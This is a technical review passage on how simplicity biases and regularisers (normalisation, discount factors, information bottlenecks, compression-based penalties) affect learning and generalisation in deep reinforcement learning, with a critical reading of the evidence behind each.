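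Almost all the damage from dropout and batch normalisation came in on-policy algorithms, which learn from actions the current policy has just taken. Dropout fails completely in one of them, TRPO, and Liu and colleagues explain that this is because different units drop out of the old and new policies, which shifts the action probabilities by more than TRPO allows in a single update. Batch normalisation may cause a milder version of the same problem. In their experiments, the network used batch statistics while learning but running averages while acting, so the policy being updated differed slightly from the one that gathered the data. In CoinRun, where the training workers used the current batch's statistics, batch normalisation helped an on-policy algorithm.

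These gains cannot come from better generalisation to new levels, because the agents were not tested on any. A penalty could still reduce overfitting to the limited experience an agent has gathered so far. But in some cases, such as the algorithm PPO on a humanoid, only the regularised agent reached a reasonable solution. This looks more like fixing an optimisation problem than choosing between two good policies.

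A simple policy can also be fragile. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* replaced multi-layer networks with linear policies and with weighted sums of bump-shaped functions. On simulated robots, both replacements achieved results about as good as the best of the time. But all three kinds of policy were "remarkably brittle" when something external disturbed the robots. The Occam bound doesn't cover such disturbances, because it applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the training data.

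### Building the preference into the network

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, set out to make large networks work in reinforcement learning by giving them a stronger simplicity bias from the start. Their measure of complexity treats the network as a function f and breaks it into waves of different frequencies, a Fourier decomposition:

c(f) = Σ k · f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

Here k is a frequency and f̃(k) is its strength in the function, so c(f) is the average frequency weighted by strength. A function with strength 8 at frequency 1 and strength 2 at frequency 5 has a complexity of 1.8. If both strengths were 5, the complexity would be 3. The simplicity score of a network design is the average of 1/c(f) over random settings of its weights, before any training.

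SimBa has three components. The first normalises each input by its running mean and variance, so that a joint speed in the hundreds cannot drown out an angle below 1. The second is a stack of residual blocks, each of which computes

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

where MLP is a small ordinary network. Each block adds a correction to x and leaves the rest alone, so a linear signal can run from input to output, and the function becomes more complicated only where the blocks contribute something. The third component is a final layer normalisation, which keeps the outputs on a steady scale.

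Lee and colleagues put this network, SimBa, into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) without changing the algorithm, and tested it on 51 tasks. On seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks, the average return rose from 136 to 706 out of a possible 1,000. On 20 easier tasks from the same suite, it rose from 679 to 823. Success at muscle-control tasks rose from 61% to 74%, and the average return on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, rose from 402 to 736. SimBa matched or beat most of the leading methods of the time with less computation. The exception was TD-MPC2 on HumanoidBench, which scored higher but used 2.5 times as much computation. When they enlarged the networks from 0.1 to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks, the ordinary network got worse while SimBa kept improving.

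The component tests used networks of nearly equal size, about 4.5 million parameters, on the dog and humanoid tasks. Adding residual connections to an ordinary network raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation raised it by 150, and all the components together raised it by 550. Designs with higher simplicity scores generally did better.

That last finding is the main evidence that simplicity explains the improvement, and it is fairly weak. Across all 12 designs tested, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54. With so few designs, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.85, and eight of the 12 were variants of SimBa, so they were hardly independent. Among the designs with input normalisation, the correlation was 0.79. But removing input normalisation from SimBa raised the simplicity score while badly hurting performance. Lee and colleagues suggest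 that the score doesn't reflect the benefit of normalisation because it is computed on evenly spread inputs, whereas real observations are uneven. That may be right, but the score still cannot account for one of SimBa's most important parts.

The score is also an indirect measure of what agents learn. Lee and colleagues computed it on untrained networks with two inputs, using a grid of 90,000 points, while the dog has 223 inputs. Earlier work had found that a network's initial complexity predicts its complexity after training, but they did not measure the complexity of their trained networks. They also measured return only on the training tasks, with no held-out levels. The results therefore show that SimBa learns faster, but not whether its policies generalise better.

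### Stable training as a rival explanation

Five of SimBa's developers also worked on its successor, SimbaV2, but explained the newer network's gains differently. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of scaling up reinforcement learning to its changing data and targets. They found that the sizes of SimBa's weights, signals and gradients fluctuated widely during training. The effective learning rate, which is the size of the gradient relative to that of the weights, drifted up in the early layers and down in the last ones.

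SimbaV2 rescales each layer's signals to length 1 and does the same to the weights after every update. It also keeps rewards on a standard scale and has the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of a single number. On 57 tasks its average normalised score was 0.892, against 0.780 for SimBa. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, SimbaV2 kept improving as the network grew, while SimBa stopped. The first SimBa paper had reported steady gains from more updates per step of experience, even without periodic resets, but in the later tests SimBa levelled off beyond one or two updates per step, depending on the tasks.

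A weight penalty can improve training by raising the effective learning rate, without making the policy simpler. In a network with normalisation after each layer, doubling a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, so shrinking them cannot make the function smoother. Shrinking them does raise the effective learning rate, because the next update is larger relative to the weights.

In *XQC*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) offer a more precise version of the stability account. They measured the condition number of the critic's loss, which is the ratio of its sharpest curvature to its gentlest. If the ratio is 1,000, a step small enough to be safe in the sharpest direction makes very slow progress in the gentlest. They trained 12 designs on a task where a simulated dog has to trot, and the designs with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns. The best design combined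 batch normalisation, fixed-length weights and a critic that predicts a distribution. An algorithm that uses this design, also called XQC, was competitive with SimbaV2 across 55 tasks with about 4.5 times fewer parameters.

This too is a correlation across a dozen designs, and on a single task, so it shares some weaknesses with the evidence for SimBa. The general idea does have independent support. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied agents that learn small corrections to an existing policy. Without normalisation, the critic failed almost entirely on a peg-insertion task. Two kinds of normalisation fixed this and performed about equally well, and the paper attributes the failure to mismatched scales between signals.

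Evidence from pruned networks is more ambiguous. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that sparsity, the absence of many possible connections, is enough to let larger networks keep improving. A sparse network could count as simpler because it has fewer weights to describe, but the paper attributes the difficulty of scaling to optimisation failures, such as units that stop responding and networks that lose the ability to learn from new data.

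Both explanations could be true, since a smooth function may also be easier to train. To separate them, researchers would need to measure the trained policies on realistic observations and test them on new levels. For now, stable training is the better-supported explanation for faster learning on a fixed task.

### Penalising the function itself

A penalty can also act on the policy's behaviour directly, whatever its weights happen to be. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of complexity measures found weight norm unreliable, turned their own measure into such a penalty. They take two observations x₁ and x₂ and blend them in varying proportions:

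x(α) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with α between 0 and 1

They then fit a polynomial to the network's output along this path. It is a sum of standard curves T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, called Chebyshev polynomials, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The effective degree is

ED = Σ k · |c_k|

averaged over many pairs of observations. A constant output scores zero. A straight line with c₁ = 0.3 scores 0.3, and adding a wiggle with c₃ = 0.2 raises the score to 0.9. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this quantity, and gradients pass through the curve fitting.

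Zhang and colleagues tested the effective-degree penalty on four Procgen games: Dodgeball, Fruitbot, Jumper and StarPilot. Agents trained on 500 hard levels using PPO, with or without the penalty, and then played unseen levels. The penalised agents reached higher final scores in three games and learned faster in Jumper. Unlike the tests of SimBa, this is direct evidence about new levels, but it comes from only three runs per game and a comparison with plain PPO alone. In image classification, Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalty with other penalties. It raised a small network's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%, while a penalty on the output's sensitivity to its inputs left accuracy unchanged. A version of the effective-degree penalty that needs less computation reached 90.2%, with each pass through the training images taking about 1.6 times as long as with no penalty.

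Part of the gain could come from randomness. The penalty applies to action probabilities, so an agent that acts at random everywhere has an effective degree of zero, just like one that always takes the same action. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that more random actions improved scores on new levels. Comparing agents with equally random actions would show how much the smoothness adds.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a case in which the penalty fails. They joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to pictures of a car or a truck, so that either half gave the answer. The network scored about 99.9% with and without the penalty. When they randomised the digits, accuracy fell to 48% in both cases, close to guessing. Randomising the vehicles made no difference. Ordinary training already produced a network that relied on the digits, the easier cue, and adding a preference for smooth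 functions did not change that.

A smooth policy can also be wrong because the task requires an abrupt change. If a game requires a shot at exactly the right moment, the correct policy switches actions between two very similar screens, which the penalty discourages. Some of the penalty also applies to behaviour that has no consequences, because blending two screenshots produces a double exposure that the agent will never encounter.

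### Planning less far ahead

The discount factor γ is normally part of the task, but an agent can train with a lower value than the one used to evaluate it. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens it from 100 steps to 10.

This can help an agent that plans with an imperfect model of its environment. The further ahead it plans, the more chances it has to find a route that looks good only because the model is wrong. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting, and they build on a bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has seen n samples of every action in every state, and that it plans with a discount g no greater than the true γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared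 with the best policy is at most

(γ − g) / [(1 − γ)(1 − g)] + [2 / (1 − g)²] · √[ ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n) ]

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount g in some possible environment with the given rewards. The first term is the price of short-sightedness and grows as g falls. The second is the price of errors in the model and shrinks as g falls.

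When the discount factor g is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so a single policy is optimal however the environment behaves. At higher values of g, the number of policies that could be optimal can rise as far as |A|^|S|, which is 1,024 with ten states and two actions. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar steady increase when a learner infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. The logarithm of the number of potentially optimal policies plays the same role as description length in the Occam bound.

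However, a shorter horizon helps mostly by giving errors less time to accumulate, and only a small part of the benefit comes from having fewer policies. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, going from 1,024 policies to one cuts the second term by about 30%. Shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 10 cuts the factor 2/(1 − g)² by 99%.

Arumugam and colleagues tested the idea on random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount of 0.99. The agent learned a model from 5 to 50 short runs and planned with values of g from 0 to 0.99. The loss was lowest at an intermediate g. With a very low g, the agent ignored too much of the future, and with a very high g, it exploited mistakes in the model. The best g rose as the agent got more data. *POMRL* (2022) found the same shift when the agent had more data or better prior knowledge of its environment.

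The experiments support the shape of the bound much better than its numbers. The bound is U-shaped only between roughly 50,000 and 900,000 samples, far more than these agents had. Arumugam and colleagues also got nearly a mirror image of the curve when the agent instead planned as though it would sometimes act at random.

### A lower discount as a penalty on values

Many agents learn values without a model of the environment. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r adjusts its estimate by

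V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the step size. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that training with a discount γ below the true value γₑ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as training with γₑ and three changes. The learner adds a penalty λV(s)², multiplies rewards by γₑ/γ, and multiplies the step size by γ/γₑ. The strength of the penalty is

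λ = (γₑ − γ) / (2γ)

The equivalence takes one line to check. The penalty contributes −2λV(s) to the update, so the modified update is

α(γ/γₑ)[(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s)]

The last two terms add up to −(γₑ/γ)V(s), and multiplying out gives α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], which is the original update at the lower discount.

Suppose γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9, r = 1, V(s) = 4 and V(s′) = 5. With the lower discount, γ, the bracket is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. The penalised version uses γₑ, with λ = 0.05 and a reward of 1.1, so its bracket is 1.1 + 4.95 − 4 − 0.4 = 1.65. Its step size is α/1.1, so the change is 1.5α in both versions.

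Lowering the discount factor acts like a penalty that pulls large value estimates towards zero. When the agent stores one number per state and visits all states equally often, this amounts to an L2 penalty on those numbers. Amit and colleagues tested 1,000 random four-by-four grid environments and found that a lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce, when visits were spread evenly across states, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. An ordinary L2 penalty gave similar gains.

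The penalty is also weakest where data is scarce and regularisation is most needed. It is an average over observed states, so a rarely visited state gets little regularisation and an unvisited one gets none. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan with a model. Under certain conditions, lowering the discount factor gives the same best policy as adding imaginary observations in which the agent jumps to a random state. Cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action with 1,000 samples therefore gets 100 imaginary ones and an action with 10 samples gets one, although the second estimate needs more caution.

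In their experiments, uneven data was less clearly harmful than this reasoning suggests. But in a corridor with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, none of their three regularisation methods helped once most of the data came from an agent that already acted well.

### When the horizon is too short or the value function too smooth

A short horizon can make distant rewards nearly worthless to an agent. In CoinRun, a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin, and Cobbe and colleagues used a discount of 0.999. At that discount, a coin 50 steps away is worth about 95% of its immediate value. At a discount of 0.9 it would be worth 0.5%, so almost every route would have a value near zero from the start of a level.

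A lower discount factor can also change which goal the agent pursues. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small environment with two branches, where the left branch is best at very low and very high discount factors and the right branch is best at those in between. This can happen if the left branch pays a little at once and a lot much later, while the right pays a moderate amount soon. In that case, shortening the horizon first switches the best choice from left to right, then back to left because of the small immediate reward.

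Information gathering is also among the first behaviours to disappear as the horizon shortens, because its benefits arrive late. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values reducing its own uncertainty with one that values only reward. In a diagnosis task and a choice between uncertain options, both of which require several observations, the two planners behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, the planner that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 and 22 percentage points. In a task with only one kind of observation, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor.

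Smoothing the value function is also risky because its errors spread between states. Each state's estimate is part of the target for the state before it, so a penalty that leaves a constant error of 0.01 in every one-step target can produce a total error of 1 at a discount of 0.99. At the edge of the pit, an overly smooth critic overrates the last safe-looking steps and underrates the ground just before them, and both errors distort the actor's updates.

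Zhang and colleagues applied their penalty only to the actor because, they argued, values often have to change sharply near cliffs and immediate rewards. Liu and colleagues had found that regularising the value network usually did not help. In SimBa, enlarging the critic generally improved returns while enlarging the actor tended to reduce them, which suggests that the critic has to learn the more complicated function.

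A critic can still benefit from regularisation. The peg-insertion critic barely learned without normalisation, which controls the scale of its signals but still lets values change sharply between states. Penalties on the values, such as a lower discount, are most useful when data are so scarce that much of the apparent detail is noise.

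## What is gained when a policy uses less information?

A designer can also charge the agent directly for the information behind each decision. The designer picks a default policy π₀ and trains the agent to maximise

expected return − β × (KL divergence of the agent's policy from π₀, added up over the episode)

where β is the price of a nat. A high price keeps the agent close to the default, and a low price lets it respond to whatever it sees. The same term appears in language-model training, with the pretrained model as the default. PAC-Bayes bounds also contain a KL divergence, but theirs compares distributions over whole policies, while this one compares distributions over actions.

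### What a decision costs

Suppose a controller sees the screen and sends instructions to a motor that doesn't. They share a code that gives shorter codewords to actions the default policy takes more often. If the default goes right 90% of the time, "right" takes 0.15 bits and "left" takes 3.3 bits. When the policy is random, part of each message reports only the controller's random choices, and the formula subtracts that part. The average remainder is the KL divergence, which measures how many bits the screen contributed beyond the default.

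For a single decision with reward r(s, a), the best policy has a simple form:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp[r(s, a) / β]

Over many steps, the expected future return, minus future information costs, takes the place of r.

Suppose the coin is to the agent's right in one state and to its left in another, and a step towards it earns a reward of 1. The table shows how often the best policy steps towards the coin, and the information penalty for each decision, under two default policies and two penalty weights.

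| Default | β | Coin on the right | Coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | 1 | 73%, 0.16 bits | 73%, 0.16 bits |
| Right 50% of the time | 0.2 | 99%, 0.94 bits | 99%, 0.94 bits |
| Right 90% of the time | 1 | 96%, 0.04 bits | 23%, 0.11 bits |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.2 | 99.9%, 0.15 bits | 94%, 2.8 bits |

With the second default and β = 1, the agent usually walks away from a coin on its left, even though it can see the coin. To overcome the default's nine-to-one odds, an action must be worth at least β ln 9, or about 2.2β, more than its rival, and the coin is worth only 1. With the lower β, the agent departs from the default when it needs to and uses most of its bits in the unusual case.

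### Is a random policy a simple one?

If the default policy chooses uniformly among |A| actions, the policy's KL divergence from it equals log |A| minus the policy's entropy. Penalising this divergence is then the same as adding an entropy bonus, apart from a constant per step. The constant matters when episodes vary in length, since a bonus on every step favours long episodes and a penalty on every step favours short ones. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Minimum Description Length Control* that Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) therefore has, in effect, a uniform default policy.

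That makes entropy regularisation a preference for simplicity only in a limited sense. With two buttons, "always go right" costs a full bit per step under a uniform default, although it ignores the screen completely. For any default that doesn't depend on the state, the average cost splits into two parts:

average KL = I(S; A) + D(P(a) ‖ π₀)

The first part is the information that states contain about actions. The second is a penalty for favouring some actions over others, and it disappears if the default matches the agent's overall mix of actions. MIRACLE, one of the agents that Saanum and colleagues tested, learns such a default.

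A random policy uses little information per decision, but its action sequences are as hard to compress as coin tosses. In the grid where the shortest path alternates between up and right, SAC took several different routes to the goal. Acting more randomly helped agents on new CoinRun levels, but that doesn't show that a simpler policy was the reason.

### What an agent can ignore for free

An agent can discard some information without losing any return. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. For example, two screens of the coin game are bisimilar if they differ only in the colour of a cloud. The agent can merge such states because no later reward depends on the difference.

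Exact matches are rare, so researchers measure how far two state–action pairs are from matching:

d = |difference in reward| + γ × W(next states)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The distance between any two states is d itself, so the definition is recursive. For example, if two states each loop back to themselves and one earns 0.1 more per step, then d = 0.1 + 0.9d at γ = 0.9, which gives d = 1, the same as the difference between their values.

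Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses such distances to decide how much detail an agent should keep as it learns. The error in the values that the agent computes with merged states is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how different the merged states are. With errors of 0.01 and 0.04 at γ = 0.9, the values are off by at most 0.5. More practice on the same simplified problem could reduce that limit only to 0.4, so the agent should switch to a finer abstraction. Rosas's rule is to start with a coarse abstraction and refine it as soon as the learning error falls below the abstraction error.

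To produce abstractions of every resolution, Rosas minimises

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + b × (average distance between the original pairs and their replacements)

where S̄ and Ā are the simplified states and actions. Raising b preserves more detail. The method simplifies actions as well as states because one function can need different commands in different situations. In walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted.

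On classic control problems small enough to list every state, agents performed nearly optimally after discarding much of the information about states and actions. Larger problems will be harder, because the distances depend on rewards and transitions the agent has not yet learned. An abstraction is also lossless only for the environments used to calculate it. In the 500 training levels of the coin game, the distance to the right-hand end predicts reward as well as the coin's position does, so a lossless abstraction can leave out the coin.

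### The timer in Sonic

An agent can also keep information it would do better to ignore. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding progress to the right, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard, along with clouds and background textures. Because the game is deterministic, the time on the clock corresponds to a particular place in the level, so an agent can learn to jump at a certain second instead of when it reaches an obstacle.

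Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average scores on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The timer was only a small part of the problem, because the agents still scored far below the 5,000 points they reached in training. Under the benchmark's scoring rules, described in *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), an agent earns 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level.

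Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and they isolate it by keeping the underlying game fixed and changing only its appearance. Each observation combines f(s), which has the same form in every level, with g(s), which differs between levels. Both reveal the state, so in a single level a policy can rely on either one or any mixture of them.

In a linear control problem with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 level-specific ones, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single one can. The added layers changed which solution gradient descent found, without any penalty on how much information the policy used.

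### Squeezing the representation

An information bottleneck adds such a penalty. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) gives the standard form, which is to choose a representation Z of the input X that minimises

β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

where Y is whatever the representation has to predict. Further processing can't add information about the input, so a limit on what Z contains also limits how much the agent's actions can depend on the screen.

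Reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers to serve as Y. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, use the agent's own actions instead, weighted by how much better than expected they turned out. An encoder turns each observation into a bell curve, and the agent draws z from that curve and acts on it. The loss is

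policy loss + β × (KL divergence of the encoder's curve from a standard bell curve)

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every observation gives the policy no information about what was observed, so its penalty is zero. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 gives specific information, and its penalty is about 5.5 bits. The penalty therefore blurs every detail that doesn't increase reward enough to offset it.

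The added noise can end an episode early by causing a badly timed random jump. Noise in the value estimates also makes learning less stable, much as dropout did in on-policy training. Selective noise injection, a method from Igl and colleagues, turns the noise off when the agent acts and when it estimates values, and keeps it only in part of the policy update.

One test of the combined method, IBAC-SNI, used a grid world where the agent crosses one to three rooms to reach a goal. Every episode has a new random layout, so the agent rarely sees the same state twice. IBAC-SNI solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. All the other fully trained agents solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. These results are from the training distribution, so they show that compression helped the agent learn when states rarely repeat, but not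 that it closed a performance gap between old and new layouts.

In CoinRun, all the agents were trained on 500 levels with weight decay and altered images, then tested on new levels. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered their scores on new levels of the highest difficulty, even though Cobbe and colleagues' best agent used batch normalisation. Agents with IBAC-SNI scored significantly higher than those without it, over three runs. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gradually raised the penalty on information during training. Its agent for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, could handle physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training.

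A bottleneck limits how much information a policy uses, but not where that information comes from. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets up a deterministic version of the game Pong with a progress bar that counts frames. An agent could play the whole game from the bar alone, but that strategy should fail once the game starts from a different position. One bit is enough to choose between two buttons, whether the agent gets it from the bar or from the ball. The penalty is the same for both, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the ball.

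*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) applies the idea to the demonstrator that an agent copies, rather than to the agent's own network. It proves a bound on the agent's performance in new tasks that depends on how much information the demonstrator's internal representation contains about the particular task.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI agents that develop machine-learning models and could overfit the validation data they use to compare designs. A language model condenses the agent's final strategy into a short message, and a new agent rebuilds the model using only that message and the training data. This should reduce overfitting because the Occam bound is tighter for shorter messages. If the message has 100 bits and the validation set has 10,000 examples, the rebuilt model's validation accuracy overstates its true accuracy by at most about 6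 percentage points, with 95% probability.

*IIB-LPO* (2026) applies a bottleneck to the reasoning of language models, favouring reasoning that retains little of the prompt but determines the answer. In practice, it scores reasoning by combining each token's probability and entropy, which are much easier to compute than mutual information but only roughly approximate it.

### Paying only for surprises

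An information bottleneck applied to each observation separately penalises the agent repeatedly for information it could have predicted. For example, a driver who saw the road a moment ago already knows most of what the next glance will show. Robust Predictable Control (RPC), a method by Eysenbach and colleagues, penalises only the information the agent could not predict. It maximises return while keeping the information that flows from the whole sequence of states into the whole sequence of representations below a limit C.

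In practice, RPC trains an encoder φ, a policy, and a model m that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. Each step earns

r + β [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

If the next representation takes 8 bits to specify and the model has predicted 7 of them, only one counts toward the agent's bit limit. The algorithm adjusts β during training to meet that limit. The agent can also use fewer bits by avoiding unpredictable situations. In a driving simulation, more compressed policies overtook fewer cars. The agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, which it could avoid by staying more than 30 metres behind.

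Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other bottlenecks on four simulated control tasks and two tasks with images as input. On the Walker task, with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC earned a reward of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a recurrent network with a bottleneck and about 530 for each of two methods that compress each observation separately. At that bitrate, RPC used only 2 of the 50 coordinates in its representation.

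Compressed policies also performed better when observations went missing, when a simulated four-legged robot became heavier or its feet more slippery, and when an adversary disturbed the robot. Under attack, robots that used 3 bits or more per observation flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright. These results are better evidence for compression than a higher training score, because the disturbances were absent from training. The theoretical guarantee is less useful in practice. A policy that acts only on the model's predictions, without new observations, loses at most a fraction √(C/2) of the maximum return, where C is the total information in nats. At 0.3 bits per step, that limit exceeds the whole return after about ten steps.

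RPC penalises the agent for using information from its observations, but not for information it has memorised. In a single deterministic level, the model can learn to predict every representation, so following a memorised route requires no bits from observations. With 500 levels, the agent needs about 9 bits at the start of each episode to identify the level, and can then follow the route it memorised for that level. The 10,000-bit table in the coin game therefore incurs only a small penalty, despite its large description length.

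### Actions that compress well

Saanum and colleagues put the price on the agent's behaviour instead of its observations. Their first method, SPAC, trains a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to predict the next action from recent ones, without seeing the state. The agent earns

r − β [log π(a|s) − log φ(a | recent actions)]

where φ is now the transformer's prediction. The transformer serves as a default policy that knows the agent's habits, so habitual actions are cheap. The average of the bracket is also an upper limit on the information that states give about actions.

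The second method, LZ-SAC, replaces the transformer with LZ4, a standard program for compressing files. LZ4 looks for stretches of data that have occurred before and replaces each repeat with a short reference to the earlier copy. To price an action, LZ-SAC rounds the recent actions to two decimal places, compresses them, adds the new action and compresses again. The agent earns

r − β [log π(a|s) + increase in compressed length]

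When a walking robot repeats the same cycle of movements, a compressor can encode the next movement by extending an existing reference, which adds almost nothing to the compressed length. It has to write out a new movement in full.

LZ-SAC matched or beat SAC on all eight simulated control tasks, each run five times, and usually learned faster. It also outperformed MIRACLE and RPC on most of the tasks. SPAC reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking robots, perhaps because its default kept changing as the transformer learned. But SPAC had the highest return per bit on five of the eight tasks, in part because it held some joints still.

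Some evidence suggests that compression is responsible for LZ-SAC's gains. SAC still performed worse than LZ-SAC when Saanum and colleagues halved SAC's incentive to act randomly. The gains also disappeared when they rounded actions so coarsely that every sequence looked alike, or so finely that none would compress. Favoring actions that LZ4 compresses well is also useful without a trained policy. Saanum and colleagues tested this by drawing all actions after the first 15 in an episode from each method's default, which ignored the state. On the running and walking robots, actions drawn from LZ4 produced more reward than those drawn from SAC's or MIRACLE's default.

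Running and walking suit a method that rewards repetition. LZ-SAC also learned faster than SAC on three robot-arm tasks with little repetition, where it often found a single smooth movement. All these comparisons use the training tasks, so they measure the search for a policy more than performance in new situations. In tests with noisy observations, which are closer to new situations, LZ-SAC kept the highest return at every noise level, but noise cut its performance to 20% of normal, not much better than SAC's 17%.

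Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough sequence model could learn to predict complicated behaviour, and that this behaviour would then count as simple. They suggest also penalising the description length of the sequence model.

### Learning a default from many tasks

Minimum Description Length Control (MDL-C), which Moskovitz and colleagues had published the year before, puts a price on the default policy in this way. It is for agents that face many related tasks. A control policy learns the current task and pays for deviating from a default policy, and the default policy learns what good solutions to past tasks have in common. The default minimises a two-part code:

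(bits to describe the default's weights) + (bits to describe the best actions in past tasks, given the default)

The learner maintains a probability distribution over the default's weights, and the first term is that distribution's KL divergence from a prior that favours weights near zero. Training therefore prunes every connection that doesn't help predict good actions. After each task, MDL-C stores the states and the control policy's choices, then updates the default on everything stored so far. The default starts vague and can become more elaborate as data accumulate. If the tasks are drawn independently from one source, the default's average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K tasks.

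Moskovitz and colleagues first tested MDL-C in a grid of four rooms. In one experiment, the goals were in two of the rooms for 20,000 episodes and then moved to the other two. In another, an input that had marked the rewarded location switched to marking the unrewarded one. The table gives the total regret after each change, with standard errors between about 11,000 and 29,000.

| Method | Goals in new rooms | Reversed signal |
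|---|---|---|
| MDL-C | 108,000 | 51,100 |
| Default policy with the goal hidden by hand | 123,000 | 76,900 |
| Entropy bonus only | 125,000 | 88,000 |
| Learned default with no simplicity penalty | 177,000 | 104,000 |

MDL-C's default policy learned to ignore the goal and the previous reward. It still used the agent's position and last direction of movement, which usually predict that the agent will walk to the nearest door. At the doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal, the default policy was close to random, so the control policy determined the direction. The default policy without a simplicity penalty copied the old control policy almost exactly.

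The clearest result is that this unpenalised default did worse than MDL-C's default. In the first experiment, MDL-C beat a plain entropy bonus by less than either method's standard error.

When simulated robots trained on several tasks at once, MDL-C had about 10% less regret than SAC for a walker and 6% less for a pole on a cart. On the walker, the default policy ignored several velocity readings and the label of the current task. Hiding the same inputs by hand gave only part of the benefit, so the pruning must have helped in other ways too.

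### When the saving costs too much

A bad default can stop an agent from learning at all. In one of the cart tasks, the agent had to swing a hanging pole upright and was rewarded only when it succeeded. An agent with an unpenalised default did very well if its previous task had also involved swinging the pole up, but never learned to do so if its previous task had been balancing an upright pole. The reward is too rare to teach the agent to depart from its default, and the default keeps it from the movements that would earn the reward. Lowering β helps only if the default gives those movements some probability, because the penalty for an action with zero probability under the default is infinite for any positive β.

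Compression can also make an easy task harder. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent that drops part of each observation may face a partially observed task even when the screen shows everything, so it may need a memory to act well. They describe lower reward on the training tasks as the main, and probably unavoidable, limitation of policies that use few bits. They also warn that the most informative states to explore may be the hardest to compress. An agent penalised for every surprise will tend to avoid these states, and they suggest that it could seek out information while exploring and limit its use of information only in the policy it learns.

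The loss can also come much later. If an encoder has dropped the coin's position and somebody then moves the coin, retraining only the part of the network that chooses actions won't help, because no later layer can recover what the encoder has removed. The encoder has to be retrained on the raw screens, with a penalty on information small enough that the reward gained by encoding the coin's position outweighs it.

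## What does data augmentation assume, and when does it help?

Data augmentation lets the designer specify in advance some of the screen details an agent can ignore, whereas an agent trained with an information penalty has to learn them. The designer trains the agent on altered copies of its observations, perhaps shifted by a few pixels or tinted, and keeps the recorded action and reward the same. This assumes that the alterations don't matter. If they don't, many screens that look different to the network represent the same situation, and there are fewer distinct policies to choose from.

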